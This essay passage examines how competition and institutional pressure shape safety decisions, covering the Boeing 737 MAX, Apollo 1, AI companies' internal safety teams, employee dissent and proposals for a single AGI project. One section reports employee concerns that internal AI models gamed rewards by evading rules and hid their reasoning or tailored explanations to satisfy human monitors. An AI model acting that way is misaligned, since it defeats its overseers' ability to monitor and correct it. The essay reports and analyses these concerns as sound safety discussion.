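Boeing was under both kinds of pressure when it developed the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

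In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. A month later, Boeing's head of commercial aircraft told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737, and that a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade was probably the better choice. That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, warned that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By the end of August, Boeing had launched a 737 with new engines and received commitments from five airlines for 496 of them. One analyst estimated that modifying the old aircraft would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new one.

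The 737 sits low, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions, this tended to pitch the nose up, which could lead to a stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

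Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In March 2016, the programme's leaders approved a version that could also act at low speed and move the tail surface by up to about 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with 0.6 before. Hours later, Boeing got permission from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

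Some Boeing employees knew about the danger. In 2012, a test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots respond within four seconds. In 2015, an employee asked whether the failure of one sensor could trigger MCAS, and in 2016 an employee raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation.

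Those questions came from authorised representatives, Boeing employees who checked designs on the FAA's behalf. The 2016 concerns never reached the FAA. In 2013, another representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they felt undue pressure.

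Boeing also rewarded speed. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and after the first flight the company gave its chief project engineer restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule. This award was similar to the bonus for early launches in the example above.

On Lion Air flight 610, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed. The crew of the plane's previous flight had faced the same fault and saved the plane by cutting power to the tail control, but their maintenance entry did not mention this. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA still let the model fly while Boeing worked on new software. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed three months later, and the FAA grounded the model after China, the European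 Union and Canada had done so.

Competition with Airbus explains why Boeing modified an old airframe and cared so much about cost and training, but it explains less well why warnings stayed inside the company. An earlier case also points to problems in the organisation. Boeing designed the 787 from scratch and began well before Airbus launched the A320neo, yet after battery fires on the 787 in 2013, federal investigators found weak FAA oversight, flawed safety assumptions and authorised representatives who had missed critical deficiencies.

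The two decisions also differed in the cost of the safer option. A new aircraft would have cost billions more and left Airbus ahead for years. Connecting MCAS to both sensors, as Boeing did after the crashes, would have been much cheaper, even if it had put the promise about training at risk. By January 2020, the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion. A self-interested company that understood the danger would therefore have fixed MCAS, whatever Airbus did.

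Boeing and the FAA said the certification had followed the rules, and Indonesian investigators also found faults in the sensor's repair, the airline's maintenance and the crew's response. With so many people involved, it was hard to hold anyone responsible. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution, mostly as compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

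### NASA after the Apollo 1 fire

NASA stopped crewed flights during its race with the Soviet Union to reach the Moon, after a fire in a launch-pad test on 27 January 1967 killed the three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule. The capsule contained pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and the crew would have needed at least 90 seconds to get out. NASA's review board reported in April that the people responsible for the test had not recognised it as hazardous.

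The forum essay *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* presents this as an example for AI developers, claiming that NASA halted Apollo for 20 months while the Soviets kept going and never reached the Moon. But NASA halted only crewed flights, and it launched three uncrewed Apollo missions before astronauts flew again in October 1968. The Soviet Union also stopped crewed flights for 18 months after the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died on Soyuz 1 in April 1967.

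The halt was still costly, and NASA began it without knowing that its rival would soon stop too. Engineers designed a hatch that opened in seconds, replaced flammable materials and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. NASA could stop more easily than a company could have. It had no customers to lose, Congress kept paying its staff and contractors, and its deadline for a landing was almost three years away. Its administrator could also stop every part of the programme at once.

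However, NASA stopped because three men had died, not because of a warning. In September 1966, Hilliard Paige of General Electric, a contractor, had written to NASA's spacecraft manager about the danger of fire and advised against taking too much comfort from earlier safe flights with pure oxygen.

NASA was still willing to take risks to win after the halt. In 1968, its lunar lander was late, and American intelligence suggested that the Soviets might soon send people around the Moon. NASA changed the order of its missions and sent Apollo 8 into lunar orbit that December. It was the first crewed flight of the Saturn V, which had lost two engines on its previous test. Apollo shows that one institution can stop during a race if its leaders want to, but it is weak evidence that they will act on warnings before a disaster.

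### Competing teams inside AI developers

Teams inside an AI company compete for computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling systems smarter than people, and set up a Superalignment team to do it. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then broke up the team. OpenAI's chief executive could have settled this conflict with a single instruction, but he could not settle a race between companies that way.

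Research teams have also lost priority to product teams. In *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products over safety*, a 2025 CNBC investigation carried by NBC Los Angeles, former employees said Meta had given its fundamental research unit lower priority than its generative AI group. Google had merged a research group, Google Brain, into DeepMind, which leads its AI product development. A merger like this can end competition between two research teams and still leave both under pressure to deliver products.

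In April 2025, OpenAI released a model even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off". Test scores and users' ratings had looked good, so the company overrode an impression that the testers could not easily measure. It later described the decision as "the wrong call". The decision concerned one product at one company, and OpenAI could have waited without a rival's agreement.

In *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, Dent (2026) writes that OpenAI reportedly disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026 as part of a restructuring. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that separate leaders handle biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin argues that no single team now has the whole picture.

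Specialists who sit with the engineers may spot a problem sooner, and Jain can combine what they find. But specialists in separate fields could each miss a danger that spans both, such as a model that uses hacking skills to speed up its own development. ETV Bharat (2026) reported in Hindi that OpenAI had already closed its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a safety leader, Johannes Heidecke, had also recently left. Through such changes, a company can lose knowledge about old warnings even if it keeps the same number of safety staff.

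On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted training to stop.

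One concern was that models trained by trial and error learn to get rewards by evading the rules. Another was that some internal models hid their reasoning or gave explanations designed to satisfy human monitors. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful* adds that several employees thought executives were out of touch with the danger and might put profit first.

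In response, OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Business Today notes that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining to strengthen security.

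Unnamed sources cannot show how common these doubts are, and outsiders cannot test the unreleased models. But OpenAI had already published evidence that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which makes that part of the report more credible. OpenAI also said in November that it had built Control Room, a system that lets staff track and stop the computing jobs its models run. This gives the company a power over its own teams that nobody has over competing developers, but someone still has to decide to use it.

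### What dissenters can do

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyal people try voice for longer before they leave. A credible threat to leave can make a complaint more effective. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most may leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

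Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also urged other employees to rethink their work. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Amodei called for the industry to slow down four days after the resignation, although he may already have been planning to.

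Hirschman noticed that competing companies with the same fault may exchange unhappy customers. Something similar can happen with staff. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, and Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to lead OpenAI's Preparedness team in February 2026. If each company can replace the worried researchers it loses with those leaving its rival, the departures put little pressure on either company.

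Leaving also does not protect a researcher from a danger that affects everyone. She may stay because she thinks she could prevent something worse. Hirschman warned that this reasoning can keep people in an organisation indefinitely, because the worse it gets, the more important it seems to stay.

Employees have also spoken up together, as in the July 2026 letter in which they asked Washington to support ways of pacing AI. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training partly in response, although both were reportedly still working on stronger models. The companies' own security incidents explain the pauses at least as well. The letter was also easy for executives to support, because it called for government action and not for any company to stop alone.

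A threat to leave can be much more powerful when many people make it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned, and within days he was chief executive again. Their threat worked partly because a rival employer was ready to hire them. Staff could use the same threat to stop a dangerous release, but they would first have to agree that the release was dangerous.

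Employees need to be able to speak without losing their jobs or savings. Until 2024, former OpenAI staff could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign an exit agreement promising not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after they became public. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some employees at frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers, mainly those whose jobs involve managing such risks. After the November report, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. Testifying to Congress would let them bypass managers who had rejected their warnings, although a company could still object to the release of trade secrets.

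### Turning rivals into one project

OpenAI's charter describes one way to end a race. OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

Two firms that would otherwise both deploy early could raise their total payoff in the example from 2 to 6 by joining forces. Their researchers could share test results, and neither firm would have to detect cheating by the other. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI, and it has an obvious interest in thinking its own project is better. The rival would also have to accept the help. Reuters reported that OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger during the crisis of November 2023, and that Amodei declined. A merged company would still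 have to compete with the firms that stayed outside it.

A national project that included all the leading American developers would end the commercial rivalry between them, and public money could compensate their investors. In Gan's race model, a single developer would accept many delays that three racing firms would each refuse. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. But it presented the programme as a way to win a race, and a government that judged the programme's managers by how far they were ahead of China would again reward them for launching early.

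Only an international project could also end the race between countries. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a single institution to develop the most advanced AI, with a worldwide ban on such work elsewhere. Members would share the benefits, which would compensate countries for giving up their own projects. They would have to agree on who controlled the institution and let inspectors look for secret projects. Both requirements would take much of the trust that rivals now lack.

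UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a more modest proposal on 23 November 2026. According to Business Standard, he asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight. Because developers would remain separate, the framework would keep some of the checks that competitors provide, but someone would still need the power to enforce it.

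A single project could make some internal failures worse. Staff who disagreed with its leaders could not threaten to leave for a rival, because nowhere else would do the same work. Military secrecy meant to stop spies could also keep warnings from reaching other teams. The project would also lose the chance of a competitor noticing its mistakes. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published their findings. A single organisation could reproduce this only by keeping a separate team of testers. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), worry most about how much power such a project would give to the few people in charge.

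An institution can repeat this kind of failure even after a thorough investigation, as NASA did. In 2003, foam from the fuel tank damaged the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven astronauts. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept the strikes. The accident board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger disaster. It recommended an independent engineering authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for the shuttle programme's schedule or costs. A single AI project would need a similar body with the power to stop both training and release.
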